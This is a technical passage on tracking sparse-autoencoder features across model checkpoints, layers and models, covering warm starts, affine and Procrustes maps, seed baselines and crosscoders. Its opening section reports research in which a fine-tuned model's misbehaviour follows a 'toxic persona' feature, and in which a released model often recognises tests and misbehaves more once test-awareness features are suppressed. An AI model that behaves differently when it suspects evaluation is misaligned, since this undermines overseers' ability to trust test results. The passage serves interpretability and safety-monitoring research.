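Developers can also follow numbered features without measuring rotation. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers applied the same SAE to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on datasets of correct or incorrect advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain can make a model misbehave much more broadly. Steering towards one feature, labelled "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Because the SAE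 stays frozen, an auditor can't see a column rotate, but also doesn't have to check whether the SAE's own training moved it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applies the idea to a released model by comparing the average strength of the same features in an early snapshot from post-training, the stage after pretraining, and in the final model. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the ten features that strengthened most were for fake or fictional content, including feature 462980, "fake or suspicious content". Hardly any features changed on documents like those used in pretraining. Many changed on ordinary chat prompts, but they mostly responded to the formatting of conversations. Which features an update appears to affect therefore depends on the test text.

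Anthropic thought the increase meant that the model had become better at recognising tests, and checked this by suppressing the features. The unmodified model said it was being tested in over 80% of 100 tempting scenarios, and misbehaved in none. Suppressing these features and other directions associated with testing made the model say this less often and, for some directions, raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8 or 9%. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength caused no misbehaviour.

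The comparison only works if feature 462980 means the same thing in both snapshots. The best evidence for this is that when Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on the early snapshot, almost every direction again reduced the model's remarks about being tested, usually to zero. A direction that has the same effect on behaviour before and after an update has probably kept its role. But this experiment tests the decoder column, and the reported increases depend on the encoder. Testing the label as well would require collecting the strongest examples from each snapshot separately and checking whether they support the same description.

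## Starting from the dictionary of another layer or another model

So far, warm starts have copied an SAE from the same layer of an earlier version of the model. Of two other studies, one copies the SAE of a neighbouring layer, and the other converts a small model's SAE into one for a larger model. Both measure savings compared with training from scratch. The conversion method might also be useful between checkpoints.

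### From one layer to the next

The activation after layer 6 is the activation after layer 5 plus what layer 6 adds, so an SAE for one layer should be a good starting point for the next. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this on Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and activations of width 768. For each layer, they trained an SAE with 6,144 features from scratch on 1 billion tokens. They then trained copies on the activations of adjacent layers for up to 500 million tokens, at a third of the original learning rate. The SAE for layer 6, for example, starts from the layer 5 SAE in forward transfer and from the layer 7 SAE in backward transfer.

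They scored each SAE by the fraction of loss recovered and rescaled the result for each layer:

normalised score = (S_tuned − S_frozen) / (S_scratch − S_frozen)

S_frozen is the score of the neighbour's SAE without further training. If S_frozen is 0.90, the SAE trained from scratch scores 0.98 and the transferred SAE scores 0.97, then the normalised score is (0.97 − 0.90) / (0.98 − 0.90) = 0.875, so the extra training closed seven-eighths of the gap between the frozen SAE and the one trained from scratch.

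| | Forward, 100M tokens | Forward, 500M tokens | Backward, 100M tokens | Backward, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median layer | 0.948 | 0.972 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
| Lowest | 0.439 | 0.488 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Highest | 1.003 | 1.006 | 1.052 | 1.098 |
| Layers above 1 | 1 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

Most of the benefit came within the first 100 million tokens. The lowest scores, at layers 5 and 6, are misleading because these two layers' SAEs already worked almost perfectly on each other's activations, so there was little left to improve.

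Ghilardi and colleagues conclude that transfer matches or beats training from scratch with a tenth of the tokens. On this score, "nearly matches" would be more accurate, since 18 of the 22 transferred SAEs were still slightly behind after 500 million tokens. Their conclusion relies on averages over different sets of layers. The from-scratch average includes all twelve layers, the forward average leaves out the first, and the backward average leaves out the last. The last layer is probably the hardest to reconstruct, and if so, leaving it out makes backward transfer, which came out ahead on reconstruction, look better than it is.

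The savings depend on how many SAEs still need full training. The proposed scheme trains SAEs from scratch on every second of twelve layers, which takes 6 billion tokens. The other six SAEs take 100 million or 500 million tokens each, adding 0.6 billion or 3 billion. Training all twelve from scratch takes 12 billion, so the scheme saves 45% or 25% of the tokens. The paper's main text reports savings of 42% for forward transfer and 46% for backward transfer, and its appendix does not explain the difference.

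This scheme can't save more than half of the training tokens, however fast the transfer. A single chain like SAE-Track's would take 2.1 billion tokens for the twelve layers and save over 80%, but Ghilardi and colleagues did not try one, and errors might build up along it.

### Feature 949 in three layers

Because the copies keep their numbering, Ghilardi and colleagues could compare each feature with the feature of the same number in the source SAE. They counted how many tokens the two shared among those that activate them most strongly, and among the output tokens that their decoder columns promote or suppress most. Many features, particularly the most interpretable ones, stayed the same. For example, the texts that most strongly activate feature 949 were similar in the layer 8 SAE and in the SAEs for layers 7 and 9 that started from it. Forward transfer preserved more than backward transfer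 at every layer but one.

This does check feature numbers, but the result is hard to interpret. A feature can keep its top tokens because both layers represent the same concept, or because the extra training barely changed it. Ghilardi and colleagues worry about the second possibility, since an SAE that keeps its old features may miss those specific to the new layer. They found that transferred SAEs resembled from-scratch SAEs less in deeper layers, which may be a sign of this. Looking for each preserved feature in the new layer's from-scratch SAE would help distinguish the two explanations, but they left out that comparison because of the computation it required.

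They also did not score any labels on the new layer. Human raters judged 32 features per layer and method and found about as many interpretable features in the transferred SAEs as in the others, but an interpretable feature may no longer fit its old label.

For successive checkpoints, the experiment suggests that plain copying works as long as old and new activations share the same coordinates. It gives less evidence about how much training a copy needs, because its shortest run used 100 million tokens, far more than the 5 million used for the Mistral chat model. A much shorter run might have done nearly as well. Frozen SAEs also worked better on the layer before their own than on the layer after. Perhaps an SAE handles missing concepts better than new ones. If so, reuse after an update would be harder, since a newer checkpoint is more likely to have gained concepts than lost them.

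### Turning a small model's SAE into one for a large model

Two separately trained models have no common coordinates, and if they differ in width, the old weights don't even fit the new activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solve this with affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant vector. If a is the small model's activation for a token and x the large model's, they fit one map in each direction:

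a ≈ Px + p

x ≈ Qa + q

They fit both maps together by minimising four squared errors, with α set to 1:

‖Qa + q − x‖² + ‖Px + p − a‖² + α‖P(Qa + q) + p − a‖² + α‖Q(Px + p) + q − x‖²

The first two terms penalise errors in predicting the other model's activation. The others penalise errors in recovering an activation after mapping it to the other model and back. Fitting needs only stored activations from both models on the same text, here 180,000 web passages.

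The maps then determine the new SAE. Map the large model's activation down, apply the small model's SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. In the notation of the first section, with σ for ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, this gives

z = σ(E(Px + p − b) + c) = σ(EPx + E(p − b) + c)

x̂ = Q(Dz + b) + q = QDz + Qb + q

These two lines have the form of an ordinary SAE that reads and writes the large model's activations:

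| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix | E | EP |
| Encoder constants | c − Eb | c + E(p − b) |
| Decoder matrix | D | QD |
| Decoder constants | b | Qb + q |

The maps don't change the list of feature strengths z, so each feature keeps its index. Its encoder row is multiplied by P and its decoder column by Q. In the large model, the feature fires on a token exactly when the old feature would have fired on the mapped-down activation. Its label should carry over to the extent that the map is accurate.

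Without any training, the transferred SAEs were much worse than the originals on their own models:

| Models | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

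Part of the reason is that Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768, so the transferred features cover at most 512 of the 768 dimensions. Two checkpoints of one model have the same width, so they don't have this problem.

### What the 50% counts

Chen and colleagues then continued training the transferred SAE on the large model and compared it with one started from random weights. They report that the transferred SAE for Pythia-160M reached an explained variance of around 90% with 30 to 50% fewer operations. All these SAEs were TopK with 64 active features per token, so differences in L0 don't distort the comparison. The comparison does not cover spliced loss. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than the transfer saved.

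The count includes SAE training and the fitting of the maps, which took only about 1% as many operations as a full run with 32,768 features (1.4 × 10¹⁵ against 1.2 × 10¹⁷). It leaves out two costs:

- Training the small model's SAE takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. If the 50% saving held for a full run, a developer who wanted SAEs for both models would save 29% overall. One who wanted only the large model's SAE would pay about 20% more than by training it from scratch.
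- Running the language models is excluded because Chen and colleagues assume stored activations. By the rule of thumb from the first section, running Pythia-70M on the 92 million tokens used for the maps takes 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, about nine times as many as fitting them.

The published token counts are also doubtful. By the same rule of thumb, a budget of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations is enough for roughly 400 million tokens of SAE training, but the paper reports 4 billion. This should not affect the relative saving, because both SAEs used the same training recipe.

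One drawback of a transferred start is that dead features in the small model's SAE tend to stay dead in the new one. To simplify their compute estimate, Chen and colleagues had switched off the usual mechanism for reviving dead features. Their fitted curves of error against compute are also flatter for the transferred start, so its advantage probably shrinks with more training.

### Which features transfer poorly

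To sort features by type, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences so that the grammar stayed the same but the meaning changed, for example from buying fruit to fostering animals. They classified features that fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the others, such as one for food, as semantic. This sorting is rough; for example, it classified a feature for words ending in "-bility" as semantic.

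Chen and colleagues then measured how closely each feature's influence on the next token in the small model matched that of its transferred copy in the large one. They calculated influence as the feature's strength multiplied by how much its direction raises the score of the token that actually follows. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic features transferred well and many badly. They suspect that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. They also note that structural features fire more often, and that a map fitted to minimise squared error tends to preserve frequently used directions better.

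Steering vectors can also transfer between models. A vector that made Gemma 2 2B answer in German produced German answers 83% of the time when mapped to Gemma 2 9B, compared with 85% for a vector computed on the larger model. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Vectors for languages that are more common in web text generally transferred better.

The influence test compares features with the same number, so it tests whether numbers keep their meaning, but only for the maps and before any further training. After training, Chen and colleagues measured only how far the decoder columns had rotated, which was less than from a random start. They did not check whether the trained features still fired on the same tokens or fit the old labels. Labels based on when a feature fires can also miss changes in its effects. In one of their examples, a GPT-2 small feature that switches off a later attention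 head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens) did the same in GPT-2 medium after the transfer, but also switched on a different head.

### Fitting a map between two checkpoints

If a model's activations rotated as a whole during further training, a frozen SAE would fail even though the model still represented every concept. Suppose a feature for legal language has (1, 0) as both its encoder row and its decoder column, and a contract produces the activation (3, 1). After a quarter turn, the same contract produces (−1, 3). The old feature computes −1 and stays off. Applying the same quarter turn to the feature changes its row and column to (0, 1), and it fires at 3 again.

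The best rotation has a closed-form solution, the orthogonal Procrustes fit. From centred activations a of the old checkpoint and x of the new one on the same tokens:

1. Add up the products xaᵀ over all tokens to get a matrix M.
2. Factorise M into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition.
3. Set R = UVᵀ, and replace E by ERᵀ and D by RD.

Fitting the rotation R before a warm start would especially help rare features, since brief retraining hardly moves them. The rotation moves every feature, including those that never fire in the sample.

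Fitting a map may help little in most updates. Neighbouring checkpoints are unlikely to differ by a large rotation, because all later layers would have to rotate too. The Gemma model fine-tuned on Python code is a better candidate, since its activations had moved much further from the base model's. An affine map can stretch as well as rotate, so it may compensate for a real change in the model and make an outdated label look valid. A simple safeguard is to test the old SAE with and without the map on tokens left out of the fit, before training it further.

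Some evidence suggests that rotations alone can make an SAE fail. McCann's single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied SAEs to copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than always predicting the mean. After one Procrustes rotation, fitted on a single batch, its explained variance was within 0.025 of what it achieved on its own model.

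McCann also reports that 98% of features had a counterpart in another copy's SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with the large random rotations he finds between the models, which should have rotated the decoder columns too. The SAEs may have shared their initial random weights and changed little in training. McCann says such rotations also occur between checkpoints of a single training run. That is plausible for checkpoints far apart, but for neighbouring ones it would be hard to reconcile with SAE-Track, whose SAEs followed Pythia models through training without any map between checkpoints.

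In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) fitted Procrustes maps between Pythia models of different sizes, but they applied the SAE of the finished 12-billion-parameter model to its earlier checkpoints without a map. The share of labelled concepts that fired fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features or learned less efficiently for a while. Alternatively, the activations may have shifted so that the frozen encoder no longer detected the concepts correctly. Mapping each checkpoint's activations onto the final model's would have tested this.

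Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on text generated by the previous one, with control models trained on real text. They continued training the original SAE separately for each generation, without a map, which largely restored reconstruction. In Pythia, however, classifiers that used only the one, two or five most useful features still did worse than in the control, while classifiers that used all features recovered, so the information was still there but spread over more features. In Gemma, the result varied by layer.

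Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen using a simplified SAE without sparsity. If its decoder columns form an orthonormal basis W, replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves the reconstruction unchanged because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. Each feature becomes a mixture of several old ones, which can't be detected from reconstruction scores. A real SAE's sparsity constraint discourages such mixtures, so the argument shows only that they are possible. Gupte and colleagues compared frozen SAEs with retrained ones, so their results don't show whether an SAE trained from scratch would have concentrated the information any better.

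A fitted map might reduce this mixing by moving each feature to its new direction before training begins. None of these studies tests this for checkpoints. Chen and colleagues fit maps and then continue training, but between models of different sizes. McCann fits rotations without further training, and Gupte and colleagues train further without a map. To test the idea, one could start two SAEs from the same old one, apply the map to only one of them, train both on the same new activations, and count how many features in each still fire on their old tokens.

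## Separately trained and jointly trained dictionaries as a check on inherited feature numbers

If feature 4,217 looks the same after a warm start, either the model still represents the same concept or the brief retraining hardly changed the old weights. We can't tell which from the warm-started SAE alone.

Separately trained SAEs can agree because they share starting weights. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in that collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on that shared seed.

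To follow features without inherited weights, researchers can train an SAE from scratch at every checkpoint and match the features afterwards, or train a crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once.

### A fresh SAE at every checkpoint

Stecher and colleagues followed Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M through seven checkpoints, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained separate TopK SAEs on four layers, with 64 features per activation dimension and 32 active per token. Since these SAEs have no common numbering, the group linked their features by firing pattern:

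1. Run each checkpoint on the same 20,000 tokens and record every feature's strength on every token.
2. Keep the features that fire on at least 0.5% of the tokens, which is 100 tokens.
3. For each pair of features from consecutive checkpoints, compute the correlation r between their two lists of strengths.
4. Find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, and accept the pairs with r of at least 0.5.

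A chain of accepted matches is a lineage, which serves as a feature number. The threshold is fairly loose. If two features each fire on 100 of the 20,000 tokens, always at the same strength, and share 50 of those tokens, r is about 0.5. A lineage could in principle lose half of its remaining original tokens at each of the five transitions after step 1,000 and end up with about three of the original 100.

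Features that fired on a wide variety of tokens at step 1,000 survived far more often than narrow ones. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter had an unbroken lineage to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the rates were 38% and 0.4%. If each SAE had its own random seed, the survival of the broad features is good evidence that the model kept them, because nothing else connects the SAEs. The paper's description of SAE training does not specify whether the seeds differed.

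The small training budget makes this question more important. Each SAE was trained on 4,000 batches of 64 activations, or 256,000 tokens, although an appendix gives the figure as 128,000. SAE-Track used about 1,200 times as many tokens for its first SAE and about 60 times as many for most of its warm-started SAEs. In 256,000 tokens, a feature that fires on 0.5% of them gets only about 1,300 examples. With so little training, many features probably stay close to their random starting weights.

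The survival rates also cover only a small part of each dictionary. In the final Pythia-160M checkpoint, 2,408 of the four SAEs' combined 196,608 features pass the 0.5% threshold. Someone who reuses labels mostly cares about the other 99%, since specific concepts tend to be rare.

Matching can also break down because an SAE fails. At layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's validation loss kept improving. Stecher and colleagues traced the drop to the activations, which had shrunk to about 13 effective dimensions by the end of training. Training the SAE on ten times as many tokens gave 38 active features instead of 37, so undertraining does not explain the collapse. The drop reflects a change in the shape of the activations, which a TopK SAE could no longer break into many features, rather than a loss of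 most of the information in the layer.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues then focused on persistent carriers, their term for features whose lineage covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. Roughly a third are already weakly active in the untrained model. SAE-Track also found features that lasted from the untrained model to the finished one, but each of its SAEs started from the previous one's weights, whereas Stecher and colleagues found the same persistence without that inheritance.

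The number of carriers doesn't fit the survival rates. A quarter of the active features in Pythia-160M at step 1,000 is about 800, and 43% of those, or about 340 lineages, reach the end. All of them should be carriers by the definition above, yet only 37 lineages are present at all six checkpoints. An appendix describes carriers as "root-level", meaning that their firing tokens cover those of at least ten other features. That condition would reduce the count, but the formal definition omits it.

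The group compared each carrier's firing pattern and decoder column at every checkpoint with their final values. At step 1,000, firing patterns were already close to their final form, but decoder columns were almost unrelated to their final direction and kept moving for the rest of training. This agrees with SAE-Track, where the columns of settled features also kept moving.

This result comes partly from how carriers are selected. A feature becomes a carrier only if its firing pattern correlates from one checkpoint to the next, regardless of its direction. Choosing features by decoder similarity instead would favour stable directions. A fairer comparison would follow every feature that matches on either measure. A Procrustes fit between step 1,000 and the end would also have shown how much of the change in direction comes from the whole activation space rotating.

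Stecher and colleagues tested whether the change in direction affects the model's predictions by replacing each carrier's decoder column in the final SAEs with its column from step 1,000, in all four layers at once. They measured how much the model's next-token loss rose compared with the unmodified SAEs. They did the same with the encoder rows, and compared both results with the effect of removing the carriers.

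| Change to all carriers | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Decoder columns from step 1,000 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Encoder rows from step 1,000 | +0.58 | +0.44 |

The losses are in nats, and the finished Pythia-160M has a loss of about 2.9. Putting back the old directions was about as harmful as deleting the features, and geometry explains why it can be slightly worse. If a feature fires with strength a, removing it leaves a squared error of a². Replacing its column with another unit-length column, whose cosine similarity to the right one is c, leaves a squared error of 2a²(1 − c), which is more than a² whenever c is below 0.5. The old columns were far below that. For Pythia-160M, the difference between +0.96 and +0.90 is too small to interpret, because the 95% interval for removal runs from +0.51 to +1.26.

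The carriers fire on much the same tokens at step 1,000 and at the end of training, but the encoder rows that detect them had to change as the activations changed. A monitor that reuses a frozen encoder row from an earlier checkpoint can therefore fail even though the concept still exists in the model and its label would still be correct.

However, the carriers that account for most of these losses have poor labels or none. Stecher and colleagues split the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 with low-confidence labels, many of which fire on broken Unicode characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the 32 with clearer labels raised it by 0.001 nats, which is not a measurable effect. They did not restore old directions for the 32 alone. The test therefore gives strong evidence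 that old directions stop working for features that handle text encoding, but hardly any evidence about features such as "legal language".

A realistic update is also much smaller than the change from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Restoring the columns from step 120,000 would have been closer to what a developer faces. Restoring the columns from a second SAE, trained on the final checkpoint with a different seed, would have shown how much of the loss comes from swapping parts between separate SAEs.

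One comparison does suggest that the lineages track something in the model. The group removed features that were as broad as the carriers but had matched across fewer than four checkpoints. This raised the loss in Pythia-410M by 0.14 nats, compared with 0.52 for removing the carriers. In Pythia-160M the increases were 0.57 and 0.90 nats, with overlapping intervals.

### How well two seeds agree on one checkpoint

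Any match rate between checkpoints needs to be compared with the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint from different seeds. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more seeds on Pythia-160M and two more on Pythia-410M, and the number of carriers varied by at most 12%. But two seeds can both produce about 50 carriers without producing the same ones, and the paper does not report how many features match across seeds at a single checkpoint.

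Paulo and Belrose measured this for Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder row and its decoder column both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Stecher and colleagues used a larger dictionary and about 30,000 times fewer tokens, so their baseline could well be lower, although they compared features by firing correlation rather than cosine similarity.

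Features that an SAE trained from a second seed misses can still be interpretable. One SAE had a feature for words common in formal and legal text, and its description predicted its firing with a score of 0.91. Its closest match in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.27, fired on punctuation and short connecting words. If feature 4,217 were this legal feature, a fresh SAE might lack it even if the model had not changed.

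An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. In each row, there are three SAEs trained from scratch, two on the old checkpoint with different seeds and one on the new checkpoint.

| Invented case | Match between two seeds on the old checkpoint | Match between old and new checkpoint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 40% | 0.95 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| C | 42% | 10% | 0.24 |

Cases A and B have the same match rate between checkpoints. In A, the model has hardly changed, since a second seed on the same checkpoint would have matched almost as poorly. In B, about half of the features that an SAE can reliably find are gone. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it assumes that an update is as likely to change the features most seeds find as the ones only some seeds find.

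Suppose that a warm start in case C leaves 95% of the features firing on their old tokens. The old labels would still describe when the features fire, so an analyst could keep using them. But a fresh SAE would break the new model's activations into mostly different features, so the stable numbering would come more from inheritance than from the model. The analyst therefore shouldn't conclude from the labels that the update left the model's concepts unchanged.

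The baseline also matters for the 0.6% survival rate of narrow features in Pythia-160M. A lineage has to pass five transitions between step 1,000 and the end of training. If an unchanged feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing each time, 1.3% of lineages would survive even if the model didn't change. If the same 42% of features always reappeared and the rest never did, 42% would survive. Paulo and Belrose's results are closer to the second case, because 35% of features were missing from all eight other SAEs, compared with the roughly 1% expected from independent chances. So differences between seeds probably don't explain the 0.6% rate on their own, unless the baseline for narrow features in these briefly trained SAEs was very low, which is possible.

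### Features that every seed finds

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the baseline separately for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

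The share of SAEs in which each feature appears can be used to check an individual feature number after a warm start. If feature 4,217 appears in 95% of the SAEs trained on the old checkpoint but is missing from a fresh SAE trained on the new one, the model has probably changed. If it appears in only 5% of them, its absence is uninformative.

Unstable features, which almost never reappeared, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, which almost always did. Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their rarer firing. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, and GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the description alone with 88% accuracy.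 A developer could use the descriptions to make a first guess at which features a fresh SAE would find again, without having to train one.

A feature that does not reappear can still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space but use different directions within it. For example, in three dimensions, one SAE might learn (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Each set is an orthogonal basis for the whole space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

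For features of this kind, a warm start has the advantage of keeping the old division of the space, which was arbitrary but already has labels. The fresh-SAE check cannot show this advantage. A feature's label can remain accurate through many updates even though no fresh SAE would reproduce the feature. A low match with a fresh SAE is therefore a reason to test the label, but not evidence that it is wrong.

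Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from features collected across seeds, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A developer could start a chain of warm starts from such a dictionary, so that later comparisons with fresh SAEs begin from a high baseline. But the further training, on an unchanged language model, also moved some features towards directions that other seeds rarely find. A warm start can therefore make a feature less reproducible even without a model update.

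### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It reads a token's activations from several checkpoints and describes them with one list of feature strengths. In the version used by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, each checkpoint t has its own encoder matrix E_t, decoder matrix D_t and decoder constants b_t:

z = ReLU(Σ E_t x_t + c)

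x̂_t = D_t z + b_t

L = Σ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + Σ Σ z_i ‖D_t,i‖

The first two sums run over checkpoints, and the double sum in the last line runs over checkpoints and features. Feature i has one strength z_i per token and one decoder column D_t,i per checkpoint, whose length isn't fixed. If a feature's column has length zero at the old checkpoint and length one at the new, the feature emerged in between. For two checkpoints, researchers divide the later column's length by the sum of both lengths. A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the earlier checkpoint, 0.5 means both have it equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs to the later one.

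Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, using 400 million tokens of the kind of text each model was pretrained on. They chose checkpoints based on accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of activations between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) after 128 million tokens of pretraining to over 90% after 4 billion. Replacing activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints. This held for three random seeds, but similar reconstruction does not show that the three runs found the same features.

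They then measured how much each feature helps with the agreement task. For a sentence beginning with one right and one wrong continuation, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would shift the model from the right word to the wrong one. They did this at each checkpoint, and divided the sizes of the effects by their sum. These are some of the features in the crosscoder for Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

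| Feature | Responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4897 | the word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3852 | the word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 10523 | plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6746 | nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues read this as a progression from word pieces to grammatical categories. For reused labels, the table adds information about how much the model uses a feature, which neither firing patterns nor directions capture. Feature 3852 has the same description at all three checkpoints, but it mattered to agreement at the first and last and hardly at all at the middle one. So a label can stay correct while a claim that the feature supports a certain behaviour goes out of date. The shares don't show how large the effects were, though, so a feature that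 barely mattered at any checkpoint could have the same shares as an important one.

### What a shared list of strengths hides

Each feature in the crosscoder has one strength per token, shared by all checkpoints, so it fires on the same tokens at every checkpoint. If the firing pattern of feature 4,217 changed, the crosscoder couldn't show that change in the feature itself and would have to represent it with an additional feature.

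In the earlier example, fine-tuning makes the model also use its contract direction for requests it should decline. Suppose each activation is a single number. On contracts, both checkpoints produce 3, and on those requests the old one produces 0 and the new one produces 3. A crosscoder can describe this with a contract feature, present at both checkpoints, and a request feature whose decoder column has length zero at the old one. Both descriptions are correct, but readers will see that one old feature now has two uses only if they notice that the two features have the same direction in the new model. The refusal experiment with Gemma 2 2B pointed to changes of this kind.

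The sparsity penalty can also make a feature look newer than it is. Suppose a feature should contribute 0.4 to the old checkpoint's activations and 3 to the new one's on every token where it fires. With the loss above, contributing u when the correct amount is a gives a loss of (a − u)² + u, which is lowest at u = a − 0.5, or at zero if a is below 0.5. The crosscoder therefore contributes 2.5 to the new checkpoint and nothing to the old one, so the new checkpoint's share of the decoder length is 1 instead of 0.88. The feature appears to have emerged during the update, although the old model already had it weakly.

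*Learning to Read Out* uses a variant that reduces both problems. Its penalty levels off for large contributions, so it does not shrink strong features. A feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its strength times the length of its column there exceeds a threshold, so it can lose its weaker tokens at some checkpoints. It still can't switch to different tokens, because its strengths rank the tokens in the same order at every checkpoint. The design comes from Ge and colleagues, who trained pretraining crosscoders on 800 million tokens of activations.

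A crosscoder is also awkward to use on a running model. Its encoder adds up contributions from every checkpoint, so every checkpoint has to process a new sentence before a feature's strength can be computed. A developer who wanted to monitor the new model would have to run the old one alongside it, or train a separate classifier to imitate the feature.

### Joint, separate and final-checkpoint dictionaries compared

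*Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) directly compares a joint dictionary with separate ones. Its dictionaries decompose rows of the unembedding matrix, one per vocabulary token, so the results may not hold for activations. All the dictionaries below are for Pythia-160M and have 8,192 features.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Active features per row | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for 32 checkpoints | 0.776 | 204 | 403 million |
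| A separate SAE for each of 32 checkpoints | 0.729 to 0.824 | 925 to 1,150 | 12.6 million each |
| One SAE for the final checkpoint | 0.793 on that checkpoint | 1,088 | 12.6 million |

The joint dictionary explained about as much variance as the separate SAEs with roughly a fifth as many active features. It had as many parameters as all 32 separate SAEs together, so the shared numbering does not make it smaller. Explained variance doesn't measure how well the model can still predict the next token. Replacing the final unembedding matrix with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 3.76 nats per token. The reconstruction kept the shape of the model's scores for the possible next tokens but got their scale wrong. Larger dictionaries for Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B raised the loss by 0.23 and 0.35.

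The group also tested whether a feature's history depends on how they trained the dictionary. They tracked the length of each feature's decoder column over pretraining and called a feature persistent if the column stayed long throughout. For Pythia-160M with 8,192 features, fewer than 1% of features were persistent at the lowest sparsity setting, 43% at a middle one and 83% at the highest. The higher settings also added a loss term for dead features, which may have contributed to the increase. Different seeds agreed to within about one percentage point, so the differences come from the settings rather than chance, and a developer's estimate of how many features survived pretraining would depend heavily on those settings.

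The share of features that decay also depends on which checkpoints the dictionary is trained on. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed, but this share fell to 0.02% when the group fitted another dictionary to checkpoints from step 256 onwards. The shorter period doesn't explain the drop, because restricting the main dictionary's features to the same period still gave 25%. Refitting a crosscoder with every new checkpoint could therefore change the recorded history of old features as well as their numbers.

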